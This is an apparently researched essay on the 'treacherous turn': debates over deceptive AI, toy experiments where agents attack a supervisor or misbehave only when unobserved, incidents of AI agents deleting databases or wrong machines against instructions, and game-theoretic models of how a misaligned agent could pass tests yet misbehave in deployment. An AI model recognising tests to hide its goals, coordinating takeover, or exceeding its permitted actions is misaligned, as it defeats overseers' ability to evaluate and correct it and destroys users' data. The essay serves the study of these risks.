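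Danaher objects that Bostrom's argument protects a claim about a superior mind by denying that people can infer how things are from how they seem. He compares Bostrom with sceptical theists, who respond to the problem of evil by arguing that people can't conclude that seemingly pointless suffering is pointless, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom likewise argues that people can't conclude that a seemingly friendly AI is friendly, since it may have plans beyond their understanding.

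Danaher thinks this implies that if an AI can hide its intelligence as well as its goals, some existing system might already be waiting to act. His examples from 2015 are Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that played a television quiz. One could take this implication as absurd and reject Bostrom's position, since it resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove there will be another, and people rightly live as if they did. Or one could accept it and conclude that Bostrom is not worried enough, in which case people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between the two. He asks for an agreed standard of how likely a scenario must be before people take it seriously, and suggests that a 5% or 10% risk of human extinction might meet it while an infinitesimal one would not.

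The comparison with Hume seems to me to go wrong, and in a way that helps to answer the charge.

Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity, whereas the treacherous turn gives a specific reason why one regularity would break at a particular time. That reason depends on the six premises. Nobody had reason to think Watson made plans about its operators, so a clean record was good evidence about Watson. The same record is weaker evidence about a system that can plan for months and knows who might shut it down.

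Danaher's charge is correct when a wrong goal is observationally equivalent to the intended one, because the agent's record is then no evidence either way. But this requires perfect concealment. The more likely a strategic agent is to slip visibly, the more informative a clean record is. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is strategic, and that a strategic agent would have a 50% chance of visibly slipping during the observation period. A clean record then lowers the probability that the agent is strategic to about 2.6%. If the chance of a slip is 90%, that probability falls to about 0.5%.

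That calculation assumes that an honest agent never does anything that looks like a slip. Real agents make innocent mistakes, and a supervisor who can't tell these from slips learns less from seeing either one.

People disagree about how much agents would reveal about their intentions. Bostrom allows that overseers may be able to catch an AI when it first thinks of deceiving them, but he expects that moment to be short and thinks the AI might then hide that it ever had the idea. Sam Marks, in a comment quoted below the essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are competent at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. The two-period model allows for both, since an agent that judges its chances accurately waits, while an impatient or overconfident one makes an attempt that probably fails.

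A failed attempt is evidence about both the agent that made it and other agents from the same training, which may have the same goal. If developers train the agent until such attempts stop, they may have removed the goal or taught the agent to wait, and its later good behaviour could be consistent with either.

*Context disaster*, an article on the same problem, limits its argument to an AI's outward behaviour and says that only part of that argument applies to what observers might find inside the system.

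### Turns that agents learned by trial

Goertzel suggested studying treacherous turns in AIs well below human level, and several people have built small examples. To count as a treacherous turn in Bostrom's sense, the agent should predict that turning will benefit it later and hold back for that reason. An agent can also learn the same behaviour by trial and error, but that is different because its early attempts are visible.

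*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) describes Stuart Armstrong's 2016 toy model, which borrows its characters from a Legend of Zelda video game. An agent called L wants hearts, and a shopkeeper pays it in hearts for collecting crystals. The shopkeeper uses blocks of ice to protect himself and his heart-making machine, and he can shut L down. A bow and arrow would let L break the ice and reach more crystals, as the shopkeeper wants, but L could also use it to kill him and take over the machine. Armstrong wrote a scenario, not an experiment. In it, L learns from punishment to behave, then turns on the shopkeeper once it has the means.

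Michaël Trazzi turned this into a program in 2018. His grid is 6 by 4 squares, and each episode lasts 200 steps. L has the bow from the start, but a shot at the shopkeeper kills him only half the time. L loses about 10 hearts for a miss and about 100 for using the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. After 100 steps, L gets a bow that never misses. Trazzi's agent learned to collect crystals for the first 100 steps and then kill the shopkeeper.

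It did not plan this. It used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation, so it could learn what an attack was worth only by attacking. Ashcraft and colleagues add that it had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed completely if its starting position changed. Someone who watched it train would have seen plenty of early attacks on the shopkeeper, as Goertzel would predict, but the finished agent showed only good service for 100 steps before the turn.

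Ashcraft and colleagues tried to get the same result from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. They placed L and several of the objects at random so that it could not memorise a route, and adjusted the rewards so that turning always scored higher than collecting crystals once L had the better bow. L never turned. Once it had learned to collect crystals, it stopped exploring and kept collecting them.

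The researchers then trained this behaviour directly. In four copies of the environment, L never had the better bow and earned rewards only for crystals. In four others, it had the better bow from the start and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. Two more agents learned from a version with restricted starting positions and from imitating a scripted agent. The table gives the percentage of 100 test episodes in which L attacked if and only if it had the better bow.

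| Training | Never gets the better bow | Has it from the start | Gets it partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in both kinds of environment | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| The same, starting only where attacking pays more | 100 | 97 | 75 |
| Imitating the scripted agent | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| The scripted agent itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that the two agents trained on rewards usually changed sides when the bow arrived in the middle of an episode, even though they had never seen that happen before. Nothing in the result suggests that they had been waiting for it. Ashcraft and colleagues say that they built the behaviour in and that it isn't a true treacherous turn. They got a similar result with a simpler grid, in which a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. When the supervisor was present in half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the shortcut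 only when he was absent, and did so without error.

Their failure to produce a turn naturally is weak evidence that turns are unlikely. L never learned that betrayal would benefit it, so it didn't consider betrayal and reject it. Unlike a language model, it also hadn't been trained on text about shopkeepers or people who get shut down.

The oldest of these examples involves no individual learner. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) retells a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from copying themselves ever faster, he had the program test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test, "play dead" during it, and resume copying themselves afterwards. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs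 to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

Selection removed the organisms that were fast during the test and kept the others, without any organism planning anything. Ofria had tried to stop organisms from recognising the test, but the second strategy didn't depend on recognising it.

### Getting it right on the first critical try

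Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a larger conclusion from the same timing problem. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, he worries about the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if its goal were wrong. He doesn't say that human engineers would find it impossible to align a powerful AI if they had a hundred years to work on it. He and Nate Soares make the same claim about the first try in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the terms used here, building and running such an AI is the irreversible step, and it removes the means of correction for all of humanity at once.

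Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with space probes. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software from Earth. In November 1982, they sent an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive commands. Remote updates were useful for fixing mistakes, but they could not fix one that stopped the lander from receiving them.

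He also accepts that people can practise on weaker AIs, but argues that any experiment that is safe to get wrong differs from the real case because it is safe. This is the treacherous turn applied to a whole programme of research. Watching how someone handles ten dollars is a poor guide to whether they would steal a billion, since a thief can see which sum is worth stealing.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) had already tried to clarify the claim by tying it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before AIs have that ability, people are safe because AIs can't take over. Afterwards, people depend on AIs not choosing to. Carlsmith agrees that there is a first critical try if that point ever comes, and adds that people might not know when it is happening and that more could follow. If ten such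 tries each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them did would be about 60%.

He doesn't accept that the point has to come, at least for a single AI, and he separates several ways in which it could.

| Advantage | What has to happen for humans to lose control | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent |
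| Coordination | Several agents try together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder, since cutting communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents do so over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

In the two-period model, preventing a unilateral advantage means keeping the agent's chance of success low in every period. If that chance is 0.05, the agent never turns, whatever its goal. The difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that restraining one very capable AI may require others, and the AIs could then win by acting together. They might not need to agree on anything in advance. If one visibly makes an attempt, the resulting disorder may raise the others' chances of success, and several might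 act at once.

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky agree on more than the heated debate suggests. Carlsmith points out that people learn from failures that don't kill everyone, including takeover attempts that they catch, and that people landed on the moon after practising in similar enough conditions. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that people will learn things from weaker AIs, but he denies that they will learn enough. In the discussion below his essay, some readers say that earlier critics had made him out to believe that experiments teach nothing, and others reply that his earlier writing invited that reading. The remaining question is how well lessons from weak AIs carry over to strong ones. Carlsmith considers this especially important if AIs are actively working against people's attempts to learn about their motives, but he doesn't try to settle it. The historical examples can't settle it either, because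 neither the moon landing nor Viking 1, which had a software fault, involved an adversary.

One reader asks whether the AI would face the same problem. It can't rehearse a takeover against the real world either, and it may get only one chance. That is why failure is worth nothing in the model and the agent waits for better odds, and it is also a reason to expect some attempts to fail. Another reader answers that both sides in a war have only one try, and the winner only needs to make fewer mistakes than the loser. He also doubts that a failed takeover would lead people to permanently prevent another.

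## What have experiments on AI agents shown about points of no return?

In many failed coding runs, the agent's chance of success disappears well before the log shows an obvious failure. On some tasks, supplying a missing instruction is fully effective only within the agent's first action or two. These findings come from two experiments published in 2026. Neither involved an agent with a wrong goal or an action that nobody could undo, so they are only indirect evidence about goal ambiguity. Reports of real deletions are more directly relevant but much less detailed.

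### Restarting a failed run from the middle

It's hard to tell from the log of a failed run when the run became hopeless, because an agent may recover from an error that looks serious or pursue an approach that can't work without causing any errors. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by returning a coding agent to an intermediate state of its own failed run, letting it continue from there many times, and counting the successes.

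Their central quantity is the prefix value, written here as *V*(*t*). It is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues after step *t* with the steps it has left. In a failed run, it begins at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0. Two points along the way matter most:

- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*).
- The measured point of no return is the first step from which the agent's chance of success stays at or below 0.15, judged by a 95% upper confidence bound.

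If none of 24 continuations from a step succeeds, the bound is about 0.10 and the step qualifies. A single success raises the bound to 0.19, which is too high.

The 150 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which pairs real bug reports from open-source software projects with tests that check whether a repair works. The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and had at most 100 steps per run. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of runs. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times. An agent that never solves a task has no chance of success to lose, and even a failed run tends to stay promising until late if the agent nearly always solves the task.

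To restore a state, the researchers reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and checked that the outputs and files matched. They discarded about a quarter of the runs, which did not pass this check because a command printed something unpredictable. That left 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts each. The researchers first spread the restarts thinly along each run, then added more where the success rate fell sharply or reached zero. A second, weaker agent using Qwen3.5-9B supplied another 60 failed runs, with about 345 restarts each.

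### The task was often lost before any code changed

The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the main agent's runs. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. It was usually an ordinary action, such as reading a file. The point of no return came a median of six steps later.

In one run, the agent worked on a bug in how Matplotlib, a plotting library, spaces parts of a figure. At step 5, it read the relevant section of code, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the problem was in a different section and searched for that instead. The search command changed nothing, but none of the 32 restarts from that point succeeded. The agent made its first edit at step 23, and the first failure signal appeared at step 31. A supervisor who saw only the commands would have had no reason to object at step 6. The agent's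 written reasoning included its diagnosis, but a reader would have needed to know the actual cause of the bug to recognize the mistake.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the chance fell over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had measured, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. They consider the point of no return more reliable because finding it requires only evidence that the chance of success is low, not picking the largest of several similar drops.

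A supervisor who waits for an explicit sign of failure will often step in after the point of no return. The researchers define the first failure signal as the first error message, failing test or similar result after the agent's first edit. In their run-by-run figures, 40 of the main agent's 47 runs had such a signal, and in 24 of those 40 it came after the point of no return, by a median of 24 steps. For the second agent, 36 of the 60 runs had a signal, and in 17 of those 36 it came after the point of no return.

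In one run, for example, the second agent worked on the mathematics library SymPy. The largest drop came at step 9 and the point of no return at step 41. The agent first edited the code at step 61, and the first failure signal appeared at step 65.

These counts somewhat understate the early errors in the logs, because the definition of a failure signal ignores errors before the first edit. In one run on the web framework Django, a test script the agent had written crashed at step 11, the same step at which the run passed its point of no return. The first failure signal under the definition came at step 20.

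A measured point of no return also depends on how many steps the agent has left. In the main experiment, 31% of restarts ended because the agent ran out of steps, compared with 58% for the second agent. When the researchers gave the second agent a full 100 steps after each restart, the decisive step moved later in all ten runs they checked. In some runs, then, the agent may have had a workable idea but too few steps left to carry it out.

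A certified point of no return can also be wrong. In a run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the published point of no return is step 76, yet all eight restarts from step 96 succeeded. The definition rules this out, so the certification must be wrong. Two other runs have their point of no return at step 0, so the agent was unlikely to succeed from the start and no action in the run can explain the failure.

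### Where judges saw the first mistake

Shen and colleagues also used four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of the main agent's failed runs. The models gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Position of the label | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After the largest drop, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

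Restarting the agent from just before and just after the labelled steps gave a more direct test. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall at the step the judge had marked. A human software engineer who labelled 30 of the same runs was no better at spotting trouble in time, and placed 10 of 23 labels after the point of no return.

The judges could see the whole run, which a supervisor of a live agent never can. They were also answering a slightly different question, because a step can contain a real mistake without changing the likely outcome. The results therefore show that a convincing description of an error is a poor guide to when someone needed to intervene, though the labels may still be correct as descriptions of errors. There were exceptions, including the SymPy run, where three of the four judges marked step 9.

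Judges that gave earlier warnings also raised more false alarms. OpenAI o3, the oldest of the four, placed half of its labels after the point of no return, while GPT-6 Astra placed only 7 of 46 there. But when the researchers mixed in 10 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra flagged a mistake in 8 of them, compared with 3 for o3. Ten runs are too few for a precise false alarm rate, but a supervisor who stopped an agent whenever GPT-6 Astra flagged a mistake would probably stop many successful runs.

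### A lost run can start again

A point of no return measured in one run of an agent applies only to that run, and the task may still be easy to complete if the agent starts over. In a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent's chance of success fell from about 65% after step 18 to 0 after step 19. All four judges answered "no mistake". When the researchers had the agent restart the task from the beginning with its remaining 81 steps, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

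Shen and colleagues also identified a step in 30 of the 47 runs at which starting over looked clearly better than continuing. The agent succeeded in 39% of 240 such restarts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But restarting wherever a judge marked the first mistake would have reduced the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, because the marked step often came too late in failed runs and restarting would also have interrupted successful ones.

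A fresh start worked because every run used an isolated copy of the software that the researchers could throw away. The company in the migration example can't throw away its only copy of the customer records.

The measured point of no return can therefore come before or after the irreversible step *h*. Suppose the company applied the restart method to the late-pruning agent, counting a run as successful only if every record survived. An agent that already sought the lowest bill at the start would prune the closed accounts in almost every continuation, so its point of no return would be step 0. But stopping the agent would still save every record until it deletes the old store at step 38. An agent with the intended goal would delete the old store at the same step and still succeed. The two measures differ because the restart method shows what an agent will do if nobody interferes, while *h*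 depends on what other people can still repair. The last preventable step in Gu and colleagues' labels is closer to *h*.

If the agent picked up the wrong goal partway through, perhaps by misreading a budget report at step 20, the restarts could show when this happened. The chance of success would fall at step 20, even though the next 18 commands looked correct. The company would need a realistic copy of the whole system and would have to run each continuation past the pruning at step 39 to see the result.

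### Supplying a missing instruction later

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a more direct form of ambiguity. The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 84 tasks whose instructions lacked important information and supplied it partway through each task. The missing information could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint or background.

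The researchers first measured how many actions each model usually needed when it had complete instructions. They then withheld a piece of information and sent it as an ordinary user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The agents couldn't ask for it. For comparison, some runs had complete instructions from the start and others never received the missing piece. Each combination of task, model and timing was attempted three times, for a total of 6,048 runs on three benchmarks. The score is the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

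The table gives the scores for missing goals. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with software tools, SWE-Bench Pro on code repair, and TheAgentCompany on office work at a simulated firm.

| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
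| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

According to the abstract, goal information "loses nearly all value after 10% of execution". That claim is too strong even for MCP-Atlas, where timing had the clearest effect. The score was still 0.50 when agents got the information at 30%, so it kept about a quarter of the benefit it had at 10%, and the researchers measured nothing between those points. The score fell to the level of agents that never learned the goal only when the information arrived at 70%. The paper's body more carefully describes the decline as having no sharp cutoff. In a separate significance test, goal information still helped at 30% in tasks that agents would fail without it.

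The samples are also small. The MCP-Atlas score for each of the five timings comes from 18 combinations of task and model. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is therefore a drop from 14 successes to 9, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.39 is two successes.

The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the usual number of actions still scored 0.71, far above the 0.46 for agents that never learned it. This result also contradicts the abstract's claim that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none. On TheAgentCompany, agents usually failed even with complete instructions, so the timing of clarification could make little difference.

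The useful moment on MCP-Atlas was earlier than a percentage makes it seem. Tasks there take 6 to 20 actions, so a message at "10%" arrived after the first action, or after the second in the longest tasks. In practice, this means settling the goal before the agent begins.

One MCP-Atlas task called for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis but didn't specify that the user wanted a CSV file. Agents chose JSON by default. If they learned about CSV after the first action, they produced it from the start. If they learned halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. If they learned 90% of the way through, all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

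Nothing irreversible happened there, because a JSON file is easy to convert to CSV. In Gulati and colleagues' theoretical model, actions based on missing information cannot be undone, but the experiment doesn't test that assumption. In late cases like this one, the agent may have stopped work before the message could help, or failed to redo its earlier work.

A real irreversible step would probably produce a different curve. In the late-pruning version of the migration, telling an innocent agent to keep every record could work as well at step 37 as at step 1, because the agent does the same work under either goal until then. Once it has deleted the old store and pruned the accounts, the message no longer helps.

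Agents don't reliably ask for missing information. In 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and told them that important details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models have since been superseded. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals, but that judgement relies on results from the other benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, receiving goal information earlier made no clear difference.

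The agents in both experiments were trying to do what the user wanted, as far as they understood it. Shen and colleagues' agents failed mostly because they misdiagnosed problems or ran out of time, and Gulati and colleagues' agents generally had no reason to resist a correction.

### Deletions outside controlled experiments

Reports of destructive actions show what happens when the damage is real, but they rarely include the full log. One of the more informative cases comes from the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report that OpenAI published when it introduced the models in June. According to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026), a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software), and the model deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead.

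The model could not find the machines the user named. Instead of asking, it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed their working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6. It stopped after the user objected.

The user wanted three particular machines removed, but the model acted as if any three would do. Under either goal, an agent would first search for the named machines and fail to find them, so someone reading the log up to then would have had no reason to suspect the wrong goal. The model's actions first departed from the intended goal when it turned to the other machines. The damage came at most a few commands later, and possibly immediately, since stopping a program can itself destroy unsaved work. A reviewer who compared the proposed commands with the request could still have caught the mismatch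 in time. According to Hyrax, OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to "interpreting user instructions too permissively", which puts it among the innocent cases.

GPT-5.6 also deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases while running with full access to their computers, The Decoder reports. According to OpenAI, the model was trying to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. It involved no conflict of goals, and an agent with exactly the intended goal could have made it, so someone reading the earlier log would have learned nothing about the model's goal. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also records the loss of entire databases, but its summary is AI-generated and relies on news reports.

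Users have repeatedly reported that agents mistook which system they were working on. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data. The PocketOS agent gave a similar explanation for the deletion it carried out.

Some losses are less permanent than the agent reports. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, assigned to update page numbers in William Baude's lecture notes, deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Claude reported that the files were "not restored", but Baude later recovered them from Dropbox.

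An agent with the right target can also cause damage by choosing a bad method. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an engineer at Amazon Web Services asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a tool that tracks customers' cloud costs. Kiro decided that the best approach was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the tool went down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. "Fix the bug" and "fix the bug without interrupting the service" lead to similar work while an agent investigates. The difference matters when the agent chooses a repair, and in this case the repair itself caused the outage.

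Agents sometimes violate a condition even when their instructions state it. @IT also describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database with more than 1,200 records after its user had told it 11 times not to change anything. The agent had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 such accidents offline to test whether they would happen again, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. They paired each one with a version that lacked only the suspected cause. A program checked the files and data afterwards, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account. The researchers reproduced the original harm in 96 cases, though some required older or weaker models or changes to the setup. The five current models they tested repeated the mistakes at most about 30% of the time.

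In 62 of the 108 cases there was no attacker, and the agents overlooked ordinary hazards such as a live database that the tests also used. Among 72 cases that caused damage, the most common cause was acting on the wrong target (23 cases). In another 21, the agent could take a serious action without any check or limit. Repeating a rule such as "don't change this" in the instructions did not prevent most of the harm.

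This suggests that false beliefs about a system cause more of the reported accidents than wrong goals do. But people can report only the damage they notice. They notice a deleted live database within minutes, but may not notice a few closed accounts for years.

In several of these incidents, the proposed command was the first clear sign of trouble, so preventing the damage would have depended on someone reading it before it ran. People do this badly when they have to approve many commands. @IT reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 testers each received one obviously dangerous command among their usual approval requests. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product that includes the check, so an independent test would be more convincing. Testers also did worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early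 and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a particular problem for long tasks like the migration, where the irreversible step comes near the end.

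## Can tests or readings of a model's internals reveal the goal earlier?

A company can run the whole migration on a copy of its system to find out whether an agent prunes closed accounts, rather than waiting for step 39 of the real one. Besides the commands in the log, it can also examine the reasoning the agent writes before each command or the model's internal activations.

A test on a realistic copy of the store will usually catch an agent that has innocently misread the task, as long as the test runs past the deletion at step 39. The agent prunes the copy just as it would prune the real store, and anyone who compares the records before and after will notice. A strategic agent is harder to catch, because if it recognises the copy it will leave the closed accounts alone.

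### When the agent cannot tell a test from the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a company that wants to hand a task to an agent that may be misaligned. The company can't restrict the agent's options or punish it, but it can run *N* tests that look exactly like the real task and stop the agent from remembering them, for example by starting a fresh copy from the same saved state each time. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. The agent knows how the tests work but can't tell whether the current run is one.

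In each run the agent takes a good action or a bad one. In the real task, a good action is worth *G* to the company and a bad one −1. A misaligned agent gets *R* from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Actions in tests are worth nothing, and everyone gets 0 if the company never deploys the agent.

Because all the runs look the same, the agent has to behave well with the same probability *p* in every one. If the company deploys only after *N* good results, a misaligned agent expects

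*p*<sup>*N*</sup> × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*],

which is its chance of passing every test multiplied by what it then expects from the real task. An agent that always takes the bad action never gets deployed, and one that always takes the good action gets deployed and then does something it dislikes. The best choice lies in between, at

*p* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)].

The table shows the results for *R* = 2. The last column is the company's remaining suspicion after the agent passes every test, assuming the company started with a 5% suspicion and an aligned agent always passes.

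| Tests | Chance of behaving well in each run | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then doing harm | Suspicion after a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 22% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 60% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

Chen and colleagues prove that adding tests always makes a misaligned agent more likely to fail at least one, even though it behaves better in each test when there are more of them. They call this screening. A misaligned agent that passes them all will also behave well in the real task some of the time (60% after nine tests), which they call disciplining.

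A company can instead aim to discipline misaligned agents by deploying any agent whose share of good results reaches a cutoff just below *R*/(*R* + 1). If *R* = 9 and *G* = 1, enough tests can make a misaligned agent behave well almost 90% of the time, which is worth nearly 0.8 to the company on average. Disciplining is profitable only if *R* is greater than 1/*G*. With *R* = 2 and *G* = 0.25, for example, the company loses on average by deploying a misaligned agent, even one disciplined as well as possible. When the bad action destroys records that nobody can restore, *G* is small, so screening is usually the better aim.

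### What the model assumes

The misaligned agent in the model would rather stay idle than do the job properly, but an agent seeking the lowest bill wants the old store gone whether or not it can prune afterwards. Suppose it values the migration at 8 without pruning and 10 with it. With one test, its expected value is *p* × [8*p* + 10(1 − *p*)], which is highest at *p* = 1, so it prunes in neither run. The company keeps its records but learns nothing about the agent's goal. This holds only while the agent believes it may still be in a test. If no test would plausibly last a month, it can prune on day 31.

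Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet: the company can simulate it convincingly, the company can judge the result, and the agent cares about its actions only in the real task. A migration is fairly easy to judge because someone can count the records. Longer and more valuable work is often harder to simulate and to judge.

The model also leaves out what happens after a failed test. An agent has less to lose by failing if it expects to be replaced by one with a similar goal, as Bostrom imagined.

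Chen and colleagues also consider a company that cannot commit to a policy in advance. Screening still works, because refusing an agent that failed a test is in the company's interest anyway. But the extra benefit of disciplining disappears, because once the company thinks a misaligned agent behaves well enough to be worth deploying, it has no reason to act on the test results, and the agent then has no reason to behave.

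If the company picks the number of tests at random, even an agent that remembers its earlier runs can be unsure which run is real. If the number is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, the first run is real one time in ten. The misaligned agent's best plan is to misbehave immediately, so the company catches it the other nine times. But the company must be willing to give the real job to an untested agent whenever it draws a zero. Few companies would do that with their only copy of the records, and Chen and colleagues prove that random testing without this commitment is no better than relying on the initial suspicion.

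### If some tests look real and others don't

Tests are much less informative when an agent can recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks before using it on 10,000 more. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant planted a security flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, 1,000 clean results would reduce those odds to less than 1 in 20,000. If it planted flaws only when it knew that a task was real, it would pass every test and the odds would stay even.

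That 1% depends on the assumption that the assistant doesn't adapt to being tested. Kovařík and colleagues want evaluators to state and examine assumptions like this. They don't claim that an assistant needs desires or understanding to adapt to a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had neither, switched to a low-emission mode when their software detected an emissions test. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges in tests, then rejected them after an update programmed to take effect several months later. People designed both deceptions, but Kovařík and colleagues argue that a capable AI could arrive at the same behaviour by itself.

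Chen and colleagues also study an agent that receives clues about whether a run is real but may remain unsure. They prove that a company can still screen out misaligned agents with enough tests, provided that every clue the agent might see in the real task has some minimum chance of appearing in any test.

The number of tests needed depends on how often a test looks real. Suppose the real task always looks real, 10% of the tests do too, and *R* is still 2. The agent can safely behave well in the other 90%. With nine tests, its best plan is to misbehave whenever a run looks real, and it passes all nine 39% of the time, compared with 1% when it couldn't tell tests from the real task. It takes about 90 tests to reduce this to 2%. If only one test in a thousand looks real, the agent passes nine tests 99% of the time.

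Tests that start late in the job could use fewer resources and be more convincing. Chen and colleagues mention letting an agent work for a while, pausing it, and running several copies from that point. In the migration, the company could pause the real job after step 37 and let copies of the agent carry out the remaining steps on copies of the system. Each copy would remember 37 steps of genuine work, so only what happened after the pause could reveal the test.

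### How well current models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

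These results suggest that some tests still pass for real use. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 4% of tests would look at least as real as a typical real transcript at an AUROC of 0.89, and about 16% would at 0.76. If 4% of its tests looked real, the company in the example above would need about 225 tests to match the result of 90 tests at 10%. But the transcripts came mostly from public benchmarks and ordinary chats and coding sessions, so they don't show how convincing a copy of one company's database would be.

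In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), their best model did worse than a simple human baseline. The two studies can't be compared to measure progress, because Li and colleagues show that the score depends on the method. Rewording the question changed the score by up to 0.08. The score also depended on which model wrote the real transcripts, since every judging model rated those from Claude models as more like real use.

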